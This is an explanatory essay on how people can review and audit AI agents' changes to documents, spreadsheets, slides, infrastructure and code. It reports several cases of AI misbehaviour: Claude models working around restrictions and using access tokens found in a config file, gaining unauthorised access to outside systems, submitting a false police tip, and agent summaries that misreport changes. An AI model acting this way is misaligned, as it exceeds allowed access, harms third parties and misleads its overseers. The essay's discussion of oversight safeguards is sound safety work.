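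The two sides are partly describing different jobs. Harder editing matters little to Shihipar, who now rarely edits these files by hand, but much more to someone who writes a specification together with an agent. Being able to compare versions matters for a plan that may go through five revisions, but not for an explanation that one person reads once, because it has no earlier version.

All of this is testimony, and nobody in the dispute counted how many mistakes people notice in each format. The closest studies measured other things. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested AI agents, not people, and found that 7 of 11 were more accurate with HTML tables than with Markdown ones. In *Auto-Slides* (2025), 24 researchers studied papers through generated slides and through a chat with GPT-4, and rated the slides higher for visual clarity, organisation and support for understanding. That suggests people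 like a designed layout, but the study didn't compare HTML with Markdown or test whether anyone catches mistakes.

Several commenters proposed keeping the Markdown and letting an ordinary program display it as a page. This gives the reviewer a clean diff and a readable view of the same content. Other kinds of work need a similar pairing, because each view leaves something out:

| Artifact | What a text diff shows | What a rendered view shows | Tools that join them |
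|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Changed words | Numbering, page breaks and how a passage reads | Word's tracked changes; GitHub's rendered comparison of Markdown |
| Spreadsheet | Changed inputs and formulas | Calculated values and charts | Excel's Show Changes pane; Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare |
| Slides and drawings | Changed words, sizes and positions | Overlaps, cut-off text and wrong colours | PowerPoint's Compare command; GitHub's image comparison |
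| Notebook | Changed code and notes | Stored charts and tables | nbdime |

### Prose with tracked changes

Tracked changes show a diff inside the document itself. Word strikes out deleted text and marks insertions, and a reader can accept or reject each edit separately. A lawyer can check a contract this way without knowing what a diff is.

Agents can use the same feature. Anthropic's guide to Claude for Word describes a mode in which every edit becomes a tracked revision. The agent can also work through comment threads, editing the passage each comment refers to and replying with a note on what it did. The reviewer then sees the request, the edit and the explanation side by side, which most diffs don't offer.

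Word marks revisions while Track Changes is on, but an agent that edits the saved file through code can omit those marks or write them under any author's name. Word's Compare command is a safer check because it marks the differences between the old and new documents itself. It also helps when an agent has replaced a whole paragraph to change one word. Tracked changes may then show 120 words deleted and 120 inserted, while Compare can pick out the single "shall" that became "may".

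Accepting an edit removes its marks, so the owner needs to keep the earlier version if anyone is likely to audit the document later.

### Formulas behind the numbers

A spreadsheet cell normally displays a result and hides the formula that produced it. Suppose the shop's workbook lists delivery income from six countries in cells B2 to B7, with the total below them as =SUM(B2:B7). An agent adds a row for Cyprus in the middle, which moves Finland from B7 to B8. If the agent does this in Excel, Excel changes the formula to =SUM(B2:B8). If it edits the saved file through code, the formula may stay as it was, and the total then leaves out Finland. The wrong total looks plausible, and a comparison of the old and new files shows no change to its formula.

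In *Using Claude Cowork with Excel*, a forum user who automated several financial workbooks warns of similar risks. Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, edited a saved copy through a Python library that has no access to what Excel calculates or displays. *Kale* (2026), a paper on a spreadsheet system meant to make structural changes safe, reports that users may also not realise how these changes affect their formulas.

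*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) reports that showing reviewers the formulas made no discernible difference to how many errors they found. In the experiment, 113 MBA students looked for eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups worked on paper or on screen, with or without access to the formulas, and a fifth had a printout with each formula in small type under its value. The students found only about half of the errors. Those with a printout found more than those who had only a screen, but took longer. The fifth group's layout didn't help them find errors, though it seemed to reduce the number of correct cells they reported as wrong.

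Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% and groups 83%. The groups never found anything new when they met, and only pooled what their members had already found. If each error had been equally easy to spot and the three members had searched independently, the expected figure would have been

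1 − (1 − 0.63)³ = 0.95.

The gap suggests that some errors were hard for everyone to find, so adding reviewers helps less than the simple formula predicts. Rushing doesn't explain these rates, because the students had to spend 45 minutes on the inspection even if they wanted to stop earlier (Panko, 2006, *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*). In an earlier experiment mentioned in the same paper, experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster than others but found almost exactly the same share of errors.

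Panko (2016) reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that the average detection rate for spreadsheet errors was 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. The rate varied a lot between errors. In one of the experiments, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, and fewer than 60% found even the simplest.

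Panko reports that one person inspecting program code usually finds 20–40% of the errors, so spreadsheets don't look worse than text by this measure. The comparison favors spreadsheets, because the experiments planted different faults and some of the spreadsheets were very small. Still, these figures don't support moving a budget out of Excel on the grounds that people will find more errors in text.

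Small error rates matter because formulas feed into one another. Over 14 laboratory studies of people building spreadsheets, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong. If a total depends on n cells and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, the chance of at least one error is 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. Agents may well make fewer errors than the people in these studies did, but *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) points out that AI can create systematic errors that it repeats consistently. A reviewer who looks for the one formula that differs from its neighbours won't notice a column in which all 500 formulas share the same fault.

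### How office agents show their changes

The main office agents now highlight their edits, but the highlighting doesn't always last. In Excel, Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, highlights changes on the grid and marks modified sheets with a green tab, but these marks disappear when its turn ends (*What's New in Excel (April 2026)*, 2026). Someone who opens the workbook the next day has to use the Show Changes pane to see what changed. On the web, that pane now has an icon for edits made with Copilot (*What is New in Excel for May 2026*, 2026). Copilot edits the workbook directly, so anyone who dislikes the result has to undo it or restore an earlier version (Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*). Users can also choose a mode in which they approve a plan before Copilot makes changes.

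Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* says Claude highlights every cell it updates and adds explanatory comments. Users can also have it keep a history of its actions on a separate "Claude Log" sheet. The log lasts longer than a highlight, but the agent writes it itself. Anthropic's newer guide to the add-in doesn't mention the log, and notes that the add-in's activity doesn't appear in enterprise audit logs.

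Highlighting changed cells shows where an agent made a change, but not how it calculated the result. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first tried an agent that paused after each step and highlighted the affected cells. Four of the eight people who used it said the calculation was still hidden. They could click on a cell to read its formula, but doing this for hundreds of cells was impractical. The researchers then built PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses at each meaningful change and shows the formula once, along with the cells it reads from and writes to.

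Sixteen people used PISTA for one task and an ordinary agent for another. The ordinary agent made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. Sessions with PISTA revealed an average of 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 for the ordinary agent, and people were much better able to explain what the agent had done. But they completed about the same share of the requirements (53% and 50%). With so few people, a difference of 0.37 issues could easily be chance, and the count includes issues that the tool pointed out. Only six people used the display of formulas, and one said that trusting PISTA more meant not feeling "the need to be as thorough".

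Sabouri and colleagues' experiment can't show, as they conclude, that oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them rather than better review afterwards. The people using the ordinary agent had only its summary to review. A fairer comparison would have given them a finished workbook with a list of every changed formula.

Someone has to test the spreadsheet, however it is displayed. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), an agent that builds spreadsheets, participants did little testing or debugging with either the agent or the baseline, and evaluators later found formula errors in the output of both. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes running conventional spreadsheet checks on an agent's output before the user sees it, so the agent can revise formulas that fail. These checks would suit errors that a rule can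 describe, such as a total that leaves out the last row.

### Slides, drawings and notebooks

A slide can be unreadable even when its words are correct. Adding one word to a title may push it onto a second line that covers the chart below. The size of a text diff also may not reflect how much a picture has visibly changed. In SVG, a text format for pictures made of shapes, changing one number can move every shape, while individually moving 40 boxes too slightly to see changes at least 40 numbers.

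Reviewers need images of both versions. GitHub can show two images side by side, with a slider between them, or with one faded over the other. For PowerPoint files, a program can export each slide of the old and new decks as an image and extract the words for a text diff. The images don't show speaker notes or animations, so the text diff should include the notes, and someone may have to play the animations.

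Notebooks store results next to the code. If an agent edits the code without running it again, the diff shows the new code while the rendered notebook still shows the old chart. Tools such as nbdime can display code and stored results together but can't verify that the code produced those results. A separate program should run the whole notebook from the top before anyone reviews the charts.

### A delivery slide with its source

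Suppose the shop gives its retailers a one-page slide of delivery fees. The owner keeps the text in a Markdown file under version control, and a program such as Marp turns it into a slide with a fixed template. The owner asks an agent to raise the Austrian fee to 7 euros and add a note that orders placed before 1 March keep the old fee. The agent edits the Markdown and opens a pull request:

```
 | Country | Delivery fee |
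 |---------|--------------|
-| Austria | €5           |
+| Austria | €7           |
 | Belgium | €5           |
 | Croatia | €6           |
 | Denmark | €6           |
 | Estonia | €7           |
 | Finland | €7           |
+
+Orders placed before 1 March keep the old fee.
```

A build program that the agent can't change then does the following:

1. It generates a slide from the old text and another from the new text, using the same template and fonts.
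2. It saves a picture of each at the same size.
3. It makes a third picture that marks every pixel that differs.
4. It attaches all three to the pull request, next to the text diff.

The note is missing from the "after" picture because the slide was already full and the note fell below the bottom edge. The diff doesn't show this problem. The owner asks the agent to shorten the table's heading space, and the program makes new pictures. If the agent had also raised the Belgian fee, the diff would have shown that change more clearly, because a 5 that becomes a 7 is easy to miss in a picture.

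Once the owner approves the text, the program publishes the slide from it. Nobody edits the slide by hand, since the next build would overwrite the edit.

It is tempting to let the program decide which visual changes deserve attention. A simple measure is the share of pixels that differ,

d = changed pixels / all pixels.

A 1,920 by 1,080 slide has 2,073,600 pixels. If a wrong digit in a fee alters 400 of them, d, the share of pixels changed, is about 0.02%. A harmless margin adjustment could shift all the text and change 5%. A program that reported only changes above 0.1% would flag the margin and miss the fee. The measure can find slides that haven't changed at all, so the owner can skip those pictures, but it can't rank the rest by importance.

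This arrangement takes work to set up, and the template limits what the agent can design. It makes sense for a price list that changes every month, but much less for a one-off explanation. *String* (Song, Kwak and Chang, 2026) describes a more general pairing, in which people see a Markdown document as a styled web page and agents see the raw text. Its main purpose is to give agents a cheaper interface, so it is evidence that the pairing works technically, but not that it helps reviewers catch more faults.

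### A generated view or the agent's own account

An agent could save people this trouble by writing a short summary of its changes. Some products already encourage users to rely on such summaries. In Chris Menard Training's walkthrough *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)*, Copilot lists its changes and the user clicks "Done" to accept them.

The summary can repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent believes that it changed only the Austrian fee, it will probably say so in the summary. A program draws the picture of the slide from the text, so the picture shows the Belgian fee whatever the agent believes. Agents' accounts also go wrong in practice, as with the pull request descriptions that claimed changes missing from the code.

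A fixed program also produces the same view from the same source every time, so an auditor can run it again a year later and check that the owner saw what the record contains. An agent asked to summarise the same change twice may mention different things, and a reader can't tell from either summary what it left out.

Fixed programs miss things too. Excel's change history has gaps, for example, but people can learn what they are. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* describes how Copilot can summarise that history and how users can open the underlying record themselves. This arrangement is sensible because Excel, not the agent, records the changes. The agent helps people find their way through the record, and they can check any line that matters.

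The view is independent only if the agent can't change the program that generates it. An agent with permission to edit the slide template could, accidentally or deliberately, hide a table row that is still in the text. Template changes therefore need their own review, and the build should use the last approved version until a change is approved.

The annotated page that Shihipar recommends for code review falls somewhere in between. If the agent writes the whole page, it also copies out the diff, and could drop or alter a line. It would be safer for a program to insert the real diff and for the agent to write only the margin notes, labelled with their author. The reader still gets the colours and explanations, and the agent can use the notes to explain why it made the change, which no rendering program could supply.

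## How can changes to live systems be previewed and traced afterwards?

An agent that directly changes a live checkout page or cloud server affects customers at once, whereas a slide can wait in a pull request until its owner approves it. Declarative configuration adds a waiting stage for live systems. Someone describes the state the system should be in, such as "delivery to Austria costs 7 euros", and a tool works out how to reach it. Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, sets up servers, databases and networks from text files.

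### From a text edit to a plan

Suppose the shop's software lets a tool read and set delivery fees through an API, and the owner keeps the fees in a text file. A change then goes through these steps:

1. The agent edits the file and opens a pull request.
2. The tool compares the file with the live fees and with its own record of what it set up before.
3. It prints a plan, which lists everything it would create, change or delete.
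4. The owner reads the plan and approves or rejects it.
5. The tool carries out the plan and updates its record.
6. The tool repeats the comparison on a schedule and reports any live fee that no longer matches the file.

Such a mismatch is usually called drift. It often happens because someone changed a setting by hand, perhaps in a hurry and for a good reason.

The tool needs its own record to tell whether a fee that is in the live shop but not in the file was deleted from the file or never managed by the tool. In this example, the agent has raised the Austrian fee as instructed but deleted Croatia's line by mistake. Last week, a colleague raised the Belgian fee on the admin page.

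| Country | Text file | Tool's record | Live shop | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7 | 5 | 5 | Change 5 to 7 |
| Belgium | 5 | 5 | 6 | Change 6 to 5 |
| Croatia | No entry | 6 | 6 | Delete the fee |
| Norway | No entry | No entry | 9 | Nothing |

The text diff shows the edits to Austria and Croatia. It omits Belgium because nobody edited that line in the file, but applying the file would undo the colleague's change on the live system. Norway appears in neither the diff nor the plan, so an agent with access to the admin page could change its fee and the tool would never report it.

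If the tool checks for drift every T hours and manual changes happen at random times, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average and T hours at most. With a daily check, that is 12 and 24 hours. Once the tool finds the change, the owner has to decide whether the file or the live shop is right. Some tools restore the file's version automatically, which removes mistakes quickly but can also undo an emergency repair.

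### One changed line that deletes a database

Suppose the shop keeps its orders in a database on RDS, Amazon's managed database service, and sets it up with Terraform. The owner asks an agent to make sure that the data is encrypted. The agent changes one word:

```
-  storage_encrypted = false
+  storage_encrypted = true
```

Many reviewers would approve this immediately. But RDS has traditionally allowed people to encrypt a database only when they create it, so Terraform can reach the desired condition only by deleting the database and building a new, empty one. In shortened form, its plan looks like this:

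```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The reviewer should reject this plan and ask the agent to copy the orders into an encrypted database first. If the plan went ahead, a backup might save the data, but the shop would run on an empty database until someone restored it.

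For live systems, the plan is the main thing to review. The text diff is still useful because it is shorter and includes the agent's comments, but it shows only the new description of the system, not the steps the tool will take to make the system match it.

Plans have gaps too. Some values, such as a new server's address, don't exist until the tool has created the server. The summary "1 to destroy" doesn't show how many orders the database holds. A run can also fail halfway, and Terraform doesn't undo the steps it has already completed.

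Terraform has a setting that makes it reject any plan that would delete a given item. This setting normally sits in the files the agent edits, so the agent could remove it along with the item. A separate check that the agent can't change is safer. It can count the deletions in each plan and require a second approval if there are any.

### When an approval can be trusted

The agent must have no way to change the live system except by editing the file, so only the tool should hold the shop's credentials. If the agent can also log in to the admin page, the owner's approval covers only the changes the agent chooses to make through the file.

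Withholding a password from an agent may not be enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the settings file for a local government's online property map contained working access tokens. Claude Mythos 5 opened the file and used the tokens to query the map's server directly. A token left in a shop's configuration files would similarly give an agent another way in, even if nobody meant the agent to use it.

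Terraform can run other programs while it prepares a plan, so an agent's edit could have effects before anyone approves it. The planning step should therefore use credentials that can read the live system but not change it.

The tool must also apply the plan that the owner approved. Suppose the owner approves a plan on Monday that changes only the Austrian fee, and a colleague raises the Belgian fee by hand on Tuesday. If the tool makes and applies a new plan on Wednesday, it will lower the Belgian fee without anyone's approval. Terraform can avoid this by saving the approved plan and later applying exactly that one. It won't apply the saved plan if its own record has changed in the meantime, though it may not detect a manual change that isn't in the record. In this example, missing the manual change does no harm because the saved plan affects only Austria.

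A hash can show whether the plan about to run is the one the owner approved. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same string. The approval system stores the hash of the plan that the owner saw, hashes the plan again just before the change, and stops if the two hashes differ.

Effects outside the system need their own approval, because restoring an old file can reverse a fee change but can't recall an email or a payment. A plan might contain the line "create email campaign" without the text of the email or the number of recipients. Whoever approves the campaign should see both, in a draft that the agent can't alter afterwards.

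### Is text safer than clicking through a console?

None of the studies described here tests whether configuring systems in text, rather than manually in a console, helps people or agents make fewer mistakes or recover faster. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of evidence published up to the end of August 2026, comes closest. It concludes that researchers have documented the growing range of agents' actions more convincingly than independent checks of agents' results or agents' ability to recover from errors. The review doesn't try to cover every study, so better evidence may exist.

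The same review argues that structured API calls are easier to control than clicks. A call names an operation and its inputs, so the service can identify the caller, reject invalid requests and record valid ones. The review also suggests that a coding agent with a narrow job, tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates an account on screen. Both points are plausible, but neither is based on measurement, and the first supports programmatic interfaces whether or not they produce text files.

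Recovery should be quicker with text because the version history keeps the old values. But text can also spread a mistake further. One wrong line in a shared template can reach 200 servers in a single run, while someone configuring them by hand would more likely get only a few wrong.

### What version history records

A Git commit contains a snapshot of the files, a link to the previous commit, a message, and the name and time that the author's computer supplied. An auditor can use it to see what the files contained and the order of the versions. The name doesn't prove who made the commit, because Git takes it from a setting that anyone can change.

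| An auditor's question | What Git's history offers | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| What did the file contain? | The full content | |
| Which version came first? | The order of commits | |
| Who made the change? | A claimed name | Signatures; the hosting site's login records |
| What had someone asked for? | Only what the message mentions | The agent's trace |
| Who approved it? | Usually nothing | The pull request on the hosting site |
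| Did it take effect? | Nothing | The log of the tool that applied it |
| What else did the agent do? | Nothing outside the repository | The trace; logs of the other systems |

Git protects the content and order with a hash chain. If cᵢ is the content of commit i and H is the hash function, the commit's identifier is

hᵢ = H(cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Each identifier depends on the one before it. If someone secretly changes the Austrian fee in the third of ten commits, h₃ and every later identifier up to h₁₀ will change. An auditor who kept a copy of the original h₁₀ will notice.

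Someone who controls the repository can alter an old commit and recompute every later identifier, leaving a chain that still looks consistent. Anyone who relies on the history should therefore regularly store the latest identifier outside the repository to detect such changes. Even then, actions that nobody recorded will be missing from the chain.

Signed commits help people check the author name a commit claims. The author's computer uses a secret key to produce a signature for the commit, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this content, but not that anyone read the change. If an agent runs on a developer's laptop and uses the developer's key, its commits look like the developer's own work. Agents therefore need separate keys and accounts, like the account GitHub gives its Copilot agent.

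Logs outside Git need similar protection, because an agent that can edit its own log can remove a step, by accident or on purpose. The software around the agent should send each event immediately to a separate store, where the agent and its operators can add entries but can't change or delete them.

A commit message can link the commit to the agent's trace by including the trace's address and hash. An auditor can use the address to find the trace and the hash to check whether anyone has altered it since. This works only if the organisation keeps the trace for as long as it might need to explain the commit. Long traces are also hard to read.

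### Searching 481 million transcripts

Even complete traces don't help until someone searches them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had access. Anthropic came across this set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

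The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but it depends on both the first filter and a model's reading of other models' transcripts.

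The incidents also partly resembled drift. The test instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each test would probably have exposed the mismatch.

### A false tip with nothing to review

In the best-known case in Anthropic's October report, the agent produced no artifact that a reviewer could have checked before it acted. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, hinting that it had seen someone matching a description near the scene, and submitted it.

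According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. The page didn't describe a suspect for anyone to match. Anthropic says the model was apparently producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

The police gave this timeline, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports it:

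| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic alerts the police | 81 |
| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They also said the website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips.

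The police and Anthropic both had records good enough for an audit, but the records didn't trigger one. The police found the tip in the website's files only after Anthropic told them about it. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so nothing in the form linked the tip to Anthropic. Anthropic could connect the tip to its model, but took ten weeks to find it.

A pause before sending could have helped, with a person or a strict automatic check reviewing the form's address and text. A different file format wouldn't have helped, because the model sent a message rather than changing a file. The same pause would also suit the other case Fortune mentions, in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first.

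Anthropic shut down the automated test and, according to the police, added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. That seems fair for the tip, though partly because of the police's spam filter.

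### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but one that edits delivery fees almost certainly would not.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

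| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and biometrics (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under EU safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a company can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, the full duties apply. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

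*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

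The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. This minimum may be too short for some audits. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a log kept for only six months would already have been deleted.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight duty. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

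- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Neither article requires a diff, a plan or any particular file format. Letting people approve a plan before the tool applies it would help them override an output, but not necessarily stop the system safely. If someone stops Terraform after it has deleted the old database but before it has created the new one, the shop has no database. The system's designers have to decide in advance where it can stop safely.

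It is also unclear how much the logs must record about the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI systems, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody really carries out. This is one reading of the law, not a ruling. In the database example, such a log might show that Terraform made a plan and someone approved it at 14:02, but not whether that person had opened the plan or knew they were supposed to check for deletions. Storing the approver's name with the hash of the plan takes little effort and would show who approved which plan, but not whether they had read it.

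## What helps when there is more to review than people can read?

As an invented example, suppose that a developer runs five coding agents, that each agent changes 2,000 lines a day, and that the developer has two hours a day for review. At 400 lines an hour, a careful pace by SmartBear's advice, the developer can read this share of the lines:

hours × reading speed / (agents × lines per agent) = 2 × 400 / (5 × 2,000) = 8%.

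Reading everything would take 25 hours a day. In the four-step chain, p₂ would be about 0.08, so about 92% of faults would get through even if every diff were perfect and the developer never missed a fault while reading.

Reviewers do have more code to review, though how much more is uncertain. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani) cites figures from GitClear, a code analysis company, that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but are only about 12% more productive than they themselves were a year earlier. The two figures have different baselines, so they don't prove that most of the extra code is worthless, but someone still has to review it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 77.8% of 239 surveyed practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. This appears to be the same survey that *Plausible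 Is Not Enough* reports.

### Smaller and separated changes

Splitting 10,000 lines into 50 pull requests still leaves 25 hours of reading, but it lets reviewers check each part in a different way. If 8,000 of the lines come from renaming one function, a program can repeat the renaming and confirm that it gets the same result. The developer then has 2,000 lines left to read, which takes five hours. This works only if the agent keeps the renaming separate from everything else.

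Many reviewers already insist on some separation of changes. In the survey, 51.0% said they put off or skip very large AI-written pull requests that nobody has broken up, and 64.9% said they do so when the description is vague. It is better to ask the agent to separate its changes before it starts. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-turn exchange in which a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed and removed the changes, then said that it couldn't create pull requests.

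Triage means deciding how much attention a change should get before anyone reads it closely. If an AI-written change passed its automatic tests, 73.6% of the respondents would probably accept a simple clean-up without further explanation, but only 5.4% would accept a change to security-sensitive code. Some proposed team rules along these lines:

- An agent's change must come with evidence that suits it, such as screenshots for a new page or a plan for undoing a database change.
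- Changes to permissions or passwords go to the person responsible for that part of the system.
- Each contributor can have only a few AI-written pull requests open at once.

These rules are sensible, but Rahman and colleagues collected opinions and didn't measure whether the rules help reviewers catch more faults. Strict entry rules could also turn away useful work from newcomers. Only 16.7% of respondents said they give suspected low-effort AI submissions from newcomers no special handling, but most preferred asking for evidence of understanding to closing the submissions outright.

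### Comparing the change with the request

Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, a system at Meta that tries to show reviewers whether a change matches the request behind it. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, any plans and linked tasks, and the description of the change. It writes down why the developer wanted the change, without seeing the code.
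2. An agent reads the code changes, but not the conversation or the description, and lists in plain language what changed. The paper calls this backtranslation.
3. A model compares the two and gives a "drift" score from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for a change that has almost nothing to do with the request. Unmet requests and risky extras raise the score, but helpful extras don't.
4. A separate tool, Spotlight, proposes places in the diff that need a person's attention, checks its proposals in a second pass, and shows the most serious few.

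For the shop, the first step might produce "charge Austrian customers 7 euros for delivery" and the second "raises the Austrian and Belgian fees from 5 to 7". Comparing them should then show that the Belgian increase was unrequested, even to a reviewer who never saw the owner's instruction.

The first step did well in tests. On 121 agent-written changes, the inferred reasons scored 0.86 when compared with reasons a researcher had written by hand. A score of 1 would mean the system found every reason and added no wrong ones. A language model judged which reasons matched.

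The drift score was less precise than its headline figure suggests. On 118 changes, it landed in the same one of five bands as a person's rating 64.4% of the time. The paper emphasises a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.907, which is

κ = 1 − (average d² observed) / (average d² expected by chance),

where d is the number of bands between the two ratings. A miss by one band counts as 1 and a miss by four bands as 16, so κ can stay high when most misses are small. The system was good at recognising perfect matches and complete failures. When people rated the drift as "moderate" or "significant", it chose the right band only about 35% of the time.

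Spotlight's task is harder. Maddila and colleagues compared it with Meta's older AI reviewer on 208 diffs in which people had found at least one real issue:

| Measure | Older AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the diff needed a comment | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Had the right place among its first five findings | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of the known issues it found | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Share of its findings that matched a known issue | 3.6% | 10.8% |

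Spotlight is clearly better than the older tool, and it used a fifth of the tokens. But someone who read only the places it marked would miss about nine in ten of the known issues. It also seems to raise more false alarms. Going by the paper's totals, it made no comment on about 62% of another 90 diffs without known issues, compared with about 95% for the older tool. For either tool, though, a comment on a real fault that people had overlooked would count as a false alarm.

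Meta then tested whether seeing the drift score changes what developers do. The test used 193 pairs of successive versions in which the first version scored above 25. The score fell by about 15 points for the 94 authors who saw it and by about 9 for the 99 who didn't, a difference of 5.76 points (p = 0.026).

This is weak evidence. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and a second test that makes fewer assumptions gave p = 0.063. Developers chose whether to use the interface that displays the score, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The outcome is also ARCTIC's own score, and developers who can see it may edit until it improves without removing faults.

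Meta has also begun to let authors publish some changes without prior review by a colleague if ARCTIC finds no problem. The company has traced no defects to these changes, but it later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early system. However, ARCTIC had selected these changes as safer, so a lower rate would have been more reassuring. Maddila and colleagues don't give the number of changes behind either rate, and Meta's data are confidential, so outsiders can't check the results.

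### Questions that a trace can answer

ARCTIC uses the conversation to find out what the developer wanted. The rest of the agent's trace can show how the agent did the work. Estes and colleagues went through their list of 11 things that reviewers want to know and worked out what a program could extract for each. Some examples:

| A reviewer's question | What the trace may show |
|---|---|
| Was the change necessary? | Whether the agent saw something fail before its first edit |
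| Does it work? | Which checks ran after the last edit, who wrote them, and whether the agent altered them between runs |
| Does it affect anything else? | Whether the agent searched for other uses of the edited code, and how many it opened |
| Did the agent try another solution? | Edits that it made and then undid |
| Should the change be smaller? | Groups of edits that served different aims |

They rate only one of the 11 questions as directly answered by the trace: which AI, model and instructions produced the change. The trace partly answers nine others, and it can't show who has the expertise to review the change.

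Partial answers can still point a reviewer to faults outside the diff. For example, the shop's agent might search for the old Austrian fee, find it on the help page too, and never open that page. A summary of the trace could show this in one line, but the diff of the fee file would look fine.

Seeing more of the trace doesn't necessarily help a reviewer, even when the reviewer is software. Estes and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues, who found that giving reviewers the full trace didn't produce the best balance between catching incorrect changes and accepting correct ones. They also cite research that found an agent's reasoning can mislead programs that check its work.

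### What AI reviewers comment on

Software already does some of the reviewing. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, its Copilot agent accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform.

AI reviewers make a narrower range of comments than people do. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, up to November 2025. Over 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. People made many such comments too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were questions or other attempts to understand the change. They also explained project conventions and asked for tests.

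Projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The agents made far more suggestions, so the totals look different:

| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted, approximately | 14,600 | 14,500 |
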